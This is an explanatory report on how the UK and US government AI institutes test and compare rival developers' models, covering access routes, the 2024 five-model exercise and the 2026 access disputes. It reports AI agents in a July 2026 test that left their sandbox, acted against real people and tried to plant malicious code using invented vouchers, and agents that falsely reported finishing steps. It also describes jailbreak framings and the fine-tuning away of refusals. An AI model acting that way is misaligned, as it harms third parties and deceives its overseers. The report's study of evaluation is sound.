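# How government AI institutes compare models from competing developers, and what they can publish

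## Government AI institutes and the models they test

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and inform their governments about what the models can do and what harm they might cause. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the second half of 2026. Both test models from competing developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a cross-developer comparison, an institute tests several companies' models on the same tasks, using the same procedure, so that their results can be compared.

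The two institutes have technical staff, some access to unreleased models, and the attention of their governments, but they do not approve models for release. A company can launch a model that neither institute has seen, or one that did badly in their tests.

### The UK institute

The British government launched its institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's official mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers set out their reasons in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper presented to Parliament. Developers already did safety research, but with "no common standard in quality or consistency". Companies did most of the testing of their strongest models themselves, and no one outside them, including governments,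 could verify the results. The government also held that companies could not do some of the necessary testing, because evaluations that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge. For instance, a test of whether a model helps with a chemical weapon depends on knowing which steps are hard, and states keep much of that knowledge secret.

The lack of a common standard is a reason for an independent body to test every developer's models in the same way, but that body could be a university or a nonprofit. Secret knowledge is a reason for a government to do the testing, but only for the part of the work that requires it. Counting how many programming tasks a model completes, for example, doesn't require a security clearance. The UK government added that a public institute could act as a trusted intermediary between companies, because competition law and concerns about intellectual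 property limit what they can tell one another.

The original plan covered four areas of testing:

- abilities that a criminal or hostile state could misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biology and chemistry
- harm to society, including manipulation, bias and loss of privacy
- the strength of the protections built into AI systems
- abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

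The same paper said that the institute is not a regulator, does not designate any system as "safe", and takes no responsibility for release decisions. A year later, *Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, said that the tests are not "government safety certificates". This is partly because of the institute's legal mandate and partly because of the limits of testing. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask. The government conceded in 2023 that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a model's abilities or show that its protections work. These limits make a certificate hard to justify, whatever the law allows.

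UK AISI also has no legal power to compel companies to share models for testing, and only new legislation could change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would have made clearer how developers should work with it. In 2026 it still relied on the companies' goodwill.

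The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. According to a notice from the trade body ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the word "security" was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks to national security and on crime. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, described the remit as clearer and more focused. The research did not narrow quite as much as the name suggests. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, includes among its headline results a survey of 2,028 people in the UK about using AI for emotional support and companionship.

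### The US center

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created within the Commerce Department. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). In April 2024 the institute signed an agreement with its British counterpart, and the two then ran several joint testing exercises.

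Under the Trump administration the US institute became CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI was to keep working with companies, as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems, but its new mandate also made it responsible for comparing models between countries as well as between companies. NIST's September 2025 release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, says that under President Trump's AI Action Plan CAISI has to evaluate the leading Chinese models, assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, and follow the state of international competition in AI. CAISI's political superiors also care which country leads. In the same release the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, welcomed the DeepSeek results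 as proof that "American AI dominates".

The center changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in general, which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. It does not mean that the center tests only systems more intelligent than people. "CAISI" remains the clearer label for work the center published before the change.

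The organization has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and by November it still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its evaluation reports, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. NIST has continued to issue guidance under the new name. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, invited public comment on a draft about how to measure the extra ability people gain from AI.

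CAISI's legal position is no stronger than UK AISI's. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives' science committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write the center into law, so at that point the center had no statute of its own. The White House finalized a framework for testing the most advanced models that August, but it is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials had not released the text to the public.

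### What the institutes measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For example, a tester gives the model a computer program with a known security flaw and checks whether the model finds it. UK AISI sorts its cyber tasks, some of which involve finding such flaws, into four levels of difficulty based on the skill and experience a person would need. Other capability evaluations are more like exams. The institute's private question sets in chemistry and biology cover general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory technique.

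Ilott and Leung explain why one such test is not enough. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model and give a quick estimate of its abilities. In red-teaming, a specialist in a particular threat works with the model at length through realistic scenarios and can follow up on anything worrying. Uplift studies resemble medical trials. Some participants attempt a task with AI and others without it, and the researchers measure how much difference the AI made. These studies come closest to measuring what a government cares about, since a model may do very well on exam questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, but they are slow because they need human volunteers.

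Many tests need a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act in several steps. A language model by itself only produces text. If the task is to break into a practice computer, the scaffold passes the model's commands to that computer, returns the output, and lets the model try again. The score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. Testers may get a higher score from the same model by writing a better scaffold, wording the instructions more helpfully or paying for more attempts, an effort they call elicitation.

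A safeguard evaluation measures how well a developer's safeguards stop users from getting harmful help. Safeguards include refusals trained into the model and filters that block dangerous answers. A simple version is to send a hundred plainly malicious requests and count how many the model answers. A more demanding version adds a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer requests its safeguards should block. For instance, a tester might tell the model that it is writing a thriller in which a chemist must explain the full recipe for a dangerous chemical. A jailbreak that works across many kinds of harmful request is called universal.

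Institutes measure safeguards in more than one way. In its study of DeepSeek's models, CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique and reported the share of malicious requests that each model answered. UK AISI has also measured how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, which is more informative when every system can eventually be jailbroken. Neither number measures danger directly. UK AISI notes that a model's willingness to answer does not show whether the answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

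Safeguards can also interfere with measuring capabilities. A model that refuses to write malicious software scores zero on a malware task, as does a model that cannot write it. A tester who wants to know what the model could do for a determined attacker has to distinguish refusal from inability, perhaps by asking the developer for a version with the safeguards off.

Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model's public release. A company might give UK AISI access to a new model some weeks before customers get it, while there is still time to fix any problems the testers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Such testing requires the developer's cooperation, which currently rests on voluntary agreements. After release, testers can usually use a model as any customer would, but with less access than the developer could provide.

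Institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. The developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. The AI Security Institute has tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, alongside closed models, whose developers do not publish the parameters.

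### From testing a model to comparing several

UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. By December 2025, when Beaumont reviewed the institute's second year, the total had passed 30. These figures suggest a fairly steady rate of about 15 models a year, but "more than 30" is too imprecise to show whether the pace was rising. They include both models that companies bring to the institute and models that are already public, which it regularly evaluates. The institute has continued to test newer models in 2026, including the two Chinese models.

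To compare models, an institute has to give them the same test. It could examine 30 models separately, each with tasks suited to that model and for its developer's benefit, and still learn little about how they differ.

Suppose a developer's new model solves 40% of a set of 50 hacking puzzles. It may be a strong model that faced hard puzzles or a weak one that faced easy puzzles. A second company reports that its model solved 70% of a different set, but the two scores cannot be compared because nobody outside the companies knows which set was harder. Now suppose one tester gives the first set to both models and to models from two other companies, using the same scaffold and allowing the same number of attempts. The first model again solves 40%, the second company's model solves 12%, and the other two solve 38% and 8%. These results place the first model at the front of the group with one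 close rival, and they show that the second company's 70% owed more to easy puzzles than to a strong model.

Institutes can compare a model with human experts as well as with other models. UK AISI gave its science questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. A model that scored 40% on both would beat the experts' average only in biology. Human scores give some idea of how much an ability matters in the world. Comparing models from different companies shows whether a result is peculiar to one developer or common to the whole industry, which a developer cannot learn by testing only its own models. UK AISI published such a comparison in May 2024, covering five models that it did not name.

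## The UK institute's 2024 test of five unnamed models

UK AISI ran the tests in April 2024 and published the results on 20 May, the day before the second international AI safety summit opened in Seoul. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), also published on 20 May, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, mentioned an earlier pre-release test of a frontier model, but the institute had not published the results of that test. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* quotes Hogarth describing the May results as the first details of model testing that the institute had been able to share with the public.

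Hogarth called the April 2024 work a "baseline" exercise. A baseline records where existing models stand, so that testers can tell whether the next one is unusual. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the institute built its baselines by periodically running its automated and agent tests on sets of public models. Not every model took every test in the April exercise, and a baseline doesn't require that.

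The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* is the main account of the exercise. It covers five large language models from "major labs", all already in public use, and labels them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, doubted that the five included OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. The two companies unveiled those systems in mid-May, after the tests had run, which supports Kleinman's view.

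The published results cover cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, models acting as agents, and safeguards. Tech.eu pointed out that they leave out bias and misinformation, and the institute described them as a subset of its results. Depending on the test, the institute recorded whether a model answered correctly, completed a task, or complied with a harmful request. Because high scores for correctness or completion indicate ability but high scores for compliance indicate weak safeguards, the scores can't sensibly be combined into a single ranking.

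### Hacking puzzles

The cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must find a piece of text (the "flag") that the puzzle's author has hidden in a file. Finding it may take several steps, such as writing a script or sending queries to a server. Each puzzle's flag is fixed, so a computer can mark the answer.

The institute used 83 public puzzles for high-school students, 12 public puzzles for university students, and 10 private ones that its own experts wrote. A scaffold let the models run code and edit files, and for harder puzzles it also gave them the specialist software that human competitors use. Each model had three attempts at each puzzle, and the puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

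The most capable models solved more than half of the school-level puzzles. At university level, they could sometimes work out what an unfamiliar program file did, but they made no progress on any other type of problem. Cryptography puzzles, such as recovering a message protected by weak encryption, were the hardest overall. There were only 12 university-level puzzles, so each one counts for more than eight percentage points of a model's score at that level. Twelve puzzles are enough to show that the models did badly, but too few to rank them.

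The private puzzles were meant to detect memorization, since solutions to public puzzles circulate online and a model may have seen them in training. Three days before publication, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had complained that developers could game evaluations by training on the test data, as Computer Weekly reported. The models did about as well on the private puzzles as on the public ones, and the AI Security Institute concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the results. However, a model with an even chance of solving each of ten puzzles will usually solve between two and eight, so a test of ten puzzles would reveal a large effect of memorization but could easily miss a modest one.

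It is also unclear how many models were given the cyber tests. The institute wrote that it gave the puzzles to "each model", which would mean five. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* and Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* both put the number at four, based on the institute's charts. Data Phoenix read the charts as showing that three of those four could solve school-level puzzles.

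Models have since solved much harder problems than these puzzles. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

### Chemistry and biology questions

All five models answered the science questions, so this part of the exercise is the best for comparing them. The institute used more than 600 private, expert-written questions in four groups: basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and the automation of biology with lab robots or remote laboratories. The models had to write out their answers instead of picking from a list. Some questions were written as if by a novice and contained a misconception that the model had to identify. Others used a specialist's heavy jargon to ask about niche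 topics.

Experts with doctorates or relevant work experience answered the same kinds of question, with web search and up to an hour for each. Two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each question on chemistry and automation. Eleven experts each answered a share of the advanced biology questions. The models' scores were averages over five runs. With so few experts per question, one unusually good or careless expert could shift the baseline used to judge the models.

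Red, Purple and Blue performed about as well as the experts. Yellow gave incomplete or partly complete answers more often than the experts and the other models, and a gap this big would turn up less than once in a thousand times if there were no real difference (p < 0.001). Green did marginally worse than the experts, but the evidence for that is much weaker (p < 0.05). If a tester compares five models with the experts at that threshold, the chance that at least one looks different can be as high as 23% even if none really is. Taken alone, Green's result could be due to chance, though Green also did badly in the agent tests.

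These are overall scores, and results varied by topic. Purple beat the experts on advanced biology questions that called for new ideas, where it suggested using particular versions of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. On questions about programming lab robots, models sometimes used commands that don't exist.

#### How far to trust the marking

Another language model marked the answers, because having experts mark thousands of long answers would have been slow and expensive. The institute tuned this grader until it agreed better with human experts, then checked it on answers it had not seen. It made the worst kind of mistake, marking an answer correct when the humans had marked it incorrect, less than 1% of the time. It was less reliable at judging which answers were partly correct.

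The institute measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for the fact that two markers will sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the automated grader and the human graders had a kappa of 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans themselves. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For example, if two graders would agree on 40% of answers by chance alone, a kappa of 0.8 means they agree on 88% and a kappa of 0.52 means they agree on about 71%.

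This matters most for Yellow, which fell short because of its partial answers, the category where the grader was weakest. If the grader was too strict about partial answers from every model, Yellow would still rank behind the other four, and only its distance from the experts would be in doubt. The comparison between models would be invalid only if the grader was biased against Yellow in particular, perhaps because of how Yellow phrased its answers.

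The institute does check for that sort of bias, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, a September 2024 description of the method. When a new model is much stronger than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, human experts typically mark 50 of its answers on each question set, and staff compare those marks with the grader's. They had found no sign that graders favored their own answers. For finished question sets, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen reported agreement of 0.75 to 0.90. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.52 because they use a different statistic, Krippendorff's alpha.

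Even with perfect marking, these questions would have tested only knowledge, as the institute acknowledged. It intended to test whether models could plan experiments, and it was already running uplift studies.

### Agent tasks

The agent tests measured how well a model could carry out software work by itself. The institute sorted tasks by how long they would take an expert engineer. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux computer or setting up a web server, would take less than an hour. Long tasks, such as building a web application, could take between four and 20 hours. Most of the tasks came from two outside collections, GAIA and a set by the evaluation group METR, and the institute wrote one short and one long task itself.

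An attempt ended when the model finished or used up its budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. The budget was 300,000 tokens for a short task and 10 million for a long one. Models tried each version of a short task ten times and each version of a long task five times.

The AI Security Institute published agent results for three models. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones, although some attempts at long tasks reached early milestones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks. The institute first lists Green among the models that took both kinds of task, but later says it did not assess Green on the long ones. The later statement is more specific and probably correct, since Green was unlikely to finish a long task and each long attempt could use 33 times as many tokens as a short one.

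The headline finding that "no current models" could handle long tasks is based on two models, Purple and Blue. It is a reasonable guess about the others if these two were the strongest of the five, and the institute said that for some problems it concentrated on the most capable models. But it did not say that Red and Yellow were weaker agents, and readers can't safely infer it, because Red matched the experts in science.

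On short tasks, models often failed because of small mistakes, such as a syntax error in their code. On long tasks, they began with good plans but then did too little testing or did not correct early mistakes. Sometimes they reported finishing steps they had not finished. A better scaffold might have prevented some of these failures. The institute compared its own scaffold with others on GAIA, where it scored 25%, just ahead of a rival at 24% but behind the leader at 32%. The agent scores are therefore better read as what these models could do with good tools than as the limit of their ability.

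The agent scores also can't be compared directly with the cyber scores. In the agent tests the institute reported the average success rate over all attempts, while in the cyber tests it counted one success in three attempts as a full success. A model that succeeds on a third of its attempts at every task would score 33% under the agent rule and about 70% under the cyber rule. So a model that solves 60% of school-level cyber puzzles and 30% of short agent tasks may be no better at hacking than at software work.

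### Harmful requests

The institute tested the safeguards of four models, Red, Purple, Blue and Green, and did not explain Yellow's absence. The questions came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and from a private set about dangerous capabilities, made up of requests for information that few people would need for an innocent purpose. An automated grader, with help from human experts, judged whether the models complied.

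The testers first asked the questions without trying to get around the safeguards. Most models complied with relatively few, but Green answered up to 28% of the private questions. Data Phoenix read the lowest figure on the private set as 8%. Every model faced the same plain requests, so this is a fair comparison of how readily each one refuses. Green's developer had built weaker safeguards against such requests than the other developers had.

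The safeguards of all four models failed under simple attacks. With five tries, the testers got each model to comply at least once with almost every question. Press readings of the charts differ slightly. Infosecurity Magazine put compliance at 90–100%, and Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* put it at 98–100%. Compliance on a single try varied much more, from 56% to 100% on the private questions by Data Phoenix's reading.

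Allowing five tries hides most of that variation. Suppose an attack works on a model 56% of the time and each try is independent. The chance that all five tries fail is 0.44^5, or less than 2%, so the model complies at least once with about 98% of questions. The gap between this model and one that always complies therefore shrinks from 44 points on one try to about two points on five. A single try is better for measuring how the models differ, although five tries better measure what a persistent user could get.

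Even the single-try figures can't be used to rank the safeguards, because the institute used a different attack on each model. It developed each attack on a small set of questions, then tested it on others to make sure it worked generally. This is a sound way to find out whether a model has a weakness that a tester can exploit with little effort. But if one model complied with 56% of questions and another with 100%, the second may have had worse safeguards, or the testers may have found a better attack for it. To tell which, they would have had to try every attack on every model, or spend the same amount of effort on each model and report the results.

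An attack might also make a model's answers worse, in which case compliance would matter less. The institute could not easily check this on the harmful questions, which had no correct answers that it could report. It instead tested the models on harmless questions about related subjects before and after an attack, and found that accuracy did not fall substantially. Extending this result to the harmful questions is a plausible inference, and the institute worded it cautiously, saying that the models "may" supply correct information as well as compliant answers.

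### Who took what

The institute used the same color for each model across tests, so its reported results can be grouped by model. The table leaves out the cyber tests because it is unclear how many models took them.

| Model | Chemistry and biology | Agent tasks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Similar to experts; ahead on some advanced biology | 20–40% of short tasks, no long tasks | Failed under simple attack |
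| Blue | Similar to experts | 20–40% of short tasks, no long tasks | Failed under simple attack |
| Red | Similar to experts | No result | Failed under simple attack |
| Green | Marginally below experts | Under 10% of short tasks; long tasks not assessed | Failed under simple attack; up to 28% compliance without one |
| Yellow | Clearly below experts | No result | No result |

Only Purple and Blue have a result for everything in the table. A reader can compare all five models on science questions, three on short software tasks and four on willingness to answer an openly harmful request. Purple and Blue are hard to tell apart because the institute reported the same wide range for both on short tasks, and neither finished a long one.

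The gaps confused people at the time. Engadget reported that the institute had tested four models, which is true only of the safeguard tests. Computer Weekly reported that all five were vulnerable to jailbreaks, although the institute had published no jailbreak result for Yellow. The institute made this mistake easy by writing that "all tested LLMs" were highly vulnerable just after introducing five models.

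In October the institute itself gave a different number. Its AI Security Institute post on early lessons refers to published results for "4 large language models from major companies", but the May account gives science results for five. The four may be the models in the safeguard tests, or the number may be a mistake.

### What the colors could tell a reader

The results published in May 2024 showed that the leading models were closer together in some respects than in others. Three of the five matched experts on science questions and a fourth nearly did, but Purple and Blue completed at least twice as many short software tasks as Green. An average over all the models or a table of best scores would have hidden how much weaker Green was as an agent.

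The shared weakness was the more important finding for policy. If only one model had failed under simple attacks, the obvious response would have been for its developer to fix it. All four models tested against them failed, which suggested that the usual method of training models to refuse was not good enough, at least as these companies were then using it, and naming the models would have added little to that conclusion.

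Consistent labels also let readers connect results across tests. Green was the weakest of the three models in the agent tests and the most willing of four to answer harmful questions without an attack. If the institute had shuffled the colors between charts, nobody outside could have known that both results came from the same model. Seeing them together is useful because a permissive model is less worrying if it can't do much. But one model is not enough to conclude that weaker models generally have weaker safeguards.

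The color labels did not show whether any of the models came from the same company. "Major labs" is plural, so there were at least two developers, but there may have been fewer than five. Developers often sell a large and a small version of a model. If Purple and Green were such a pair, the gap between them would reflect size and price, not how one company compares with its rivals. Readers outside the institute could therefore compare the models, but could only partly compare the developers.

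Without the models' names and versions, a business choosing a model could not use the results to avoid Green, and other researchers could not properly check them. The institute had released Inspect, the software it used to run the tests, and 95 of the hacking puzzles were public, so an outside team could have repeated much of the cyber work on likely candidates. But if its scores differed, the team could not have known whether the institute had made a mistake or the team had tested the wrong model.

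The developers could learn more from the results than other readers could. The AI Security Institute gave each developer detailed findings about its own model, to help it assess and improve the model's safety. A developer that recognized its scores in the published charts could work out which color represented its model and compare it with the others, still without knowing whose they were.

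## How models from rival companies reach the tester

All five models that UK AISI tested in the April 2024 exercise were already in public use, so it did not need early access. A tester can buy access to a released model like any other customer, or download it if the developer publishes the weights. To test a model before release, the tester must persuade the developer to share it. The route affects how much the tester can find out and who can prevent the test.

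### Customer access, open weights and early access

A tester with an ordinary customer account sends requests to the developer's servers and gets answers back. This is enough for exam-style questions, many agent tasks, and checking whether the public version of a model refuses harmful requests. But many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary of it. The raw text can help a tester work out whether a model failed because it lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, or treated the question as a possible test. Customers also get the model with its safeguards on. Testers need no special permission for this kind of access, but a company can close an account that breaks its terms of use, and a tester who sends thousands of questions about nerve agents looks much like a customer who is breaking them.

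A tester can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer knowing. The tester can read the raw reasoning, repeat a test years later on the same version, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. A fairly small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. This access makes open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that UK AISI has tested, the easiest to study in depth. However, the downloaded model lacks any filters that the developer runs on its own servers, so a jailbreak result for the downloaded model may not hold for the hosted one, or vice versa. The test also happens after release, when the developer can't recall weights that people have already copied, whatever the tester finds.

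Early access covers whatever the developer agrees to provide. Testers may get the customer version a few weeks before release, or a version without safeguards and some help from the company's engineers. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that the institute can switch off developers' "cyber classifiers", the filters that block help with hacking, because the companies treat it as a trusted testing partner. This avoids the problem of working out whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it. Early access is also the only route that produces findings before customers or attackers have the model.

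People who work on model access often describe it as black-box, grey-box or white-box. A black-box tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs, a white-box tester can examine its inner workings, and grey-box access is anything in between. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the defense think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers all adopt these terms. The term "pre-release access" describes only when a test took place, not how much the tester could see.

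| | Customer access | Open weights | Early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | After release | After release | Before release |
| Raw reasoning | Often only a summary | Yes | If the developer agrees |
| Safeguards off | No | Tester can remove refusals | If the developer agrees |
| Fine-tuning | For some models, under the developer's rules | Yes | If the developer agrees |
| Consent needed | Ordinary terms of use | None beyond the license | The developer's, and in 2026 sometimes the US government's |

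### What the companies have agreed to

Early access to models has always depended on promises. Just before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) reported that ministers had "encouraged" leading companies to publish their safety policies. At the summit, a group of governments and companies agreed that governments should take part in testing the next generation of models, both before and after release. The agreement was a statement of intent and did not specify which models a company would hand over, how long before launch, or with what access.

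The US AI Safety Institute signed more specific agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under which it would get major new models before and after their public release. The UK has since signed memoranda with several developers, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A memorandum of understanding records what each side intends to do and normally creates no duty that a court would enforce, though a company that backs out may damage its relationship with the institute.

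For some time the promises worked reasonably well. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, UK AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that UK AISI received recent "core frontier models" before deployment, and Google DeepMind was among the companies supplying them. In the US, Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to pre-release reviews. But within three months of Narayan's evidence, the institute cut off its own access to the strongest models and then failed to get some new ones.

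### The July pause

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents working on a hacking exercise had gone onto the open internet and acted against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It found that agents had behaved this way in 10 of 122 runs, and it found no resulting harm.

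The AI Security Institute stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It then began to tighten network controls, monitor agents live, and require testers to justify internet access each time. On 1 October it published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained.

The institute still tested OpenAI's Astra model in early September, during the pause. By 12 October it was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

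Developers have to trust a tester to contain a model with its safeguards off, and an incident like this gives them a reason to offer less access. Anthropic's public response was mild. In a statement to Axios for *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, it called for a broader conversation about testing such agents safely and said it looked forward to working with UK AISI on the incident.

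### The models that UK testers did not get

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to UK AISI first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), which relays a Financial Times story, says this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had made the model available only to a set of American organizations, so UK AISI couldn't test it as a customer either. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

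Early coverage treated the lack of a UK safety review as Anthropic's choice. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had "declined to submit" the model, and that people in Britain feared only Washington would review the most advanced AI in future.

Two weeks later, on 24 September, Politico gave a different explanation, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The companies had launched several models that week, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Anthropic's Claude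 Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. One was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software will find them in American software too. It is a stronger argument against selling the model abroad than against lending it to an ally's testers, though every extra holder adds some risk of a leak.

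The official's other reason was that the developers are American and the White House had treated "every new frontier model" this way. This is harder to reconcile with the record, because Anthropic had never bypassed UK AISI before, and the institute tested Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The policy may only have required that American testers go first, and they may have already finished with Astra. But in that case, the policy need not have kept any model from British testers for long.

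The companies' own reasons are less clear. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic's launch announcement suggests that the US government was controlling who could have Mythos 5.1. Over the summer, the administration had banned exports of the company's earlier generation of models after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get around the safeguards, then later restored access. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the September request. The reported reasons don't include UK AISI's July incident, although the Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), places the request amid White House concern about the cyber risks of more capable models.

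The hold did not last long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times carried the story as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, said the next day that UK AISI would keep its early access. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan, when asked whether the arrangement would last, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But Narayan added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

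Access has since at least partly resumed. UK AISI's December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* covers tests on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model the institute had missed. The institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off must also have had OpenAI's cooperation, whether or not they took place before release.

### How consent biases a comparison

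An institute may want to compare the newest model from each of five developers but be able to get only three. If the other two are missing because of legal delays, the gap is random and the sample is smaller but still fair. If they are missing for a reason related to how they would have scored, the results from the remaining three will be misleading, and testing those three more carefully won't help.

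A company that suspects its safeguards are weak has a reason not to submit its model for testing. Suppose five models would answer 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80% of a set of harmful requests, an average of 40%. If the developers of the two models with the highest rates withhold them, the average falls to 20%, and the industry appears twice as safe even though no model has changed.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. The September request came from a government worried about models that are unusually good at hacking. If those are the models missing from the institute's tests, its record of the best hacking score so far will be too low, and ministers who rely on it will think they have more time than they do. The September press reports fit this pattern better, and nothing in them suggests that either company was hiding a poor result.

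Developers also choose how long the test lasts. Suppose two models have equally strong safeguards, and a team of experts has a 10% chance per day of finding a universal jailbreak for either one. One developer gives the team 15 days and the other gives it three. The team has a 79% chance of breaking the first model (1 − 0.9^15) and a 27% chance of breaking the second (1 − 0.9^3). A reader who sees only "jailbroken" and "not jailbroken" will probably conclude that the developer that allowed more testing built weaker safeguards.

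Differences in the depth of access cause a similar problem. If one company supplies a version with its safeguards off and another supplies only the customer version, the first model may score much higher on hacking tasks only because it never refuses. The company that helped the tester more then gets the more alarming result, which gives companies a reason to limit access.

The timing of tests matters even when every company gives the same access for the same number of days. A pre-release model may still change, so a published weakness may be one the developer fixed before launch. A rival whose model is tested after release has already had the chance to fix such weaknesses.

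An institute can avoid much of this by waiting until every model is public and testing them all as a customer. The April 2024 exercise came close to this, and no developer could have kept its model out just by refusing early access. The institute still had to choose which five models to test, and readers who don't know the names can't judge that choice. An institute that waits also can't warn anyone before launch, and it usually can't test without safeguards. Nor can it test a model like Mythos 5.1 this way, because that model never went on general sale.

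An institute can also take the best access it can get and publish the terms next to each score: the date, the number of days, whether the safeguards were on, and which developers refused. The bias remains, but readers can guess its direction. The list of refusals is probably the most useful part and the hardest to publish, because the institute will want those companies to agree next time.

### Whether the law should compel access

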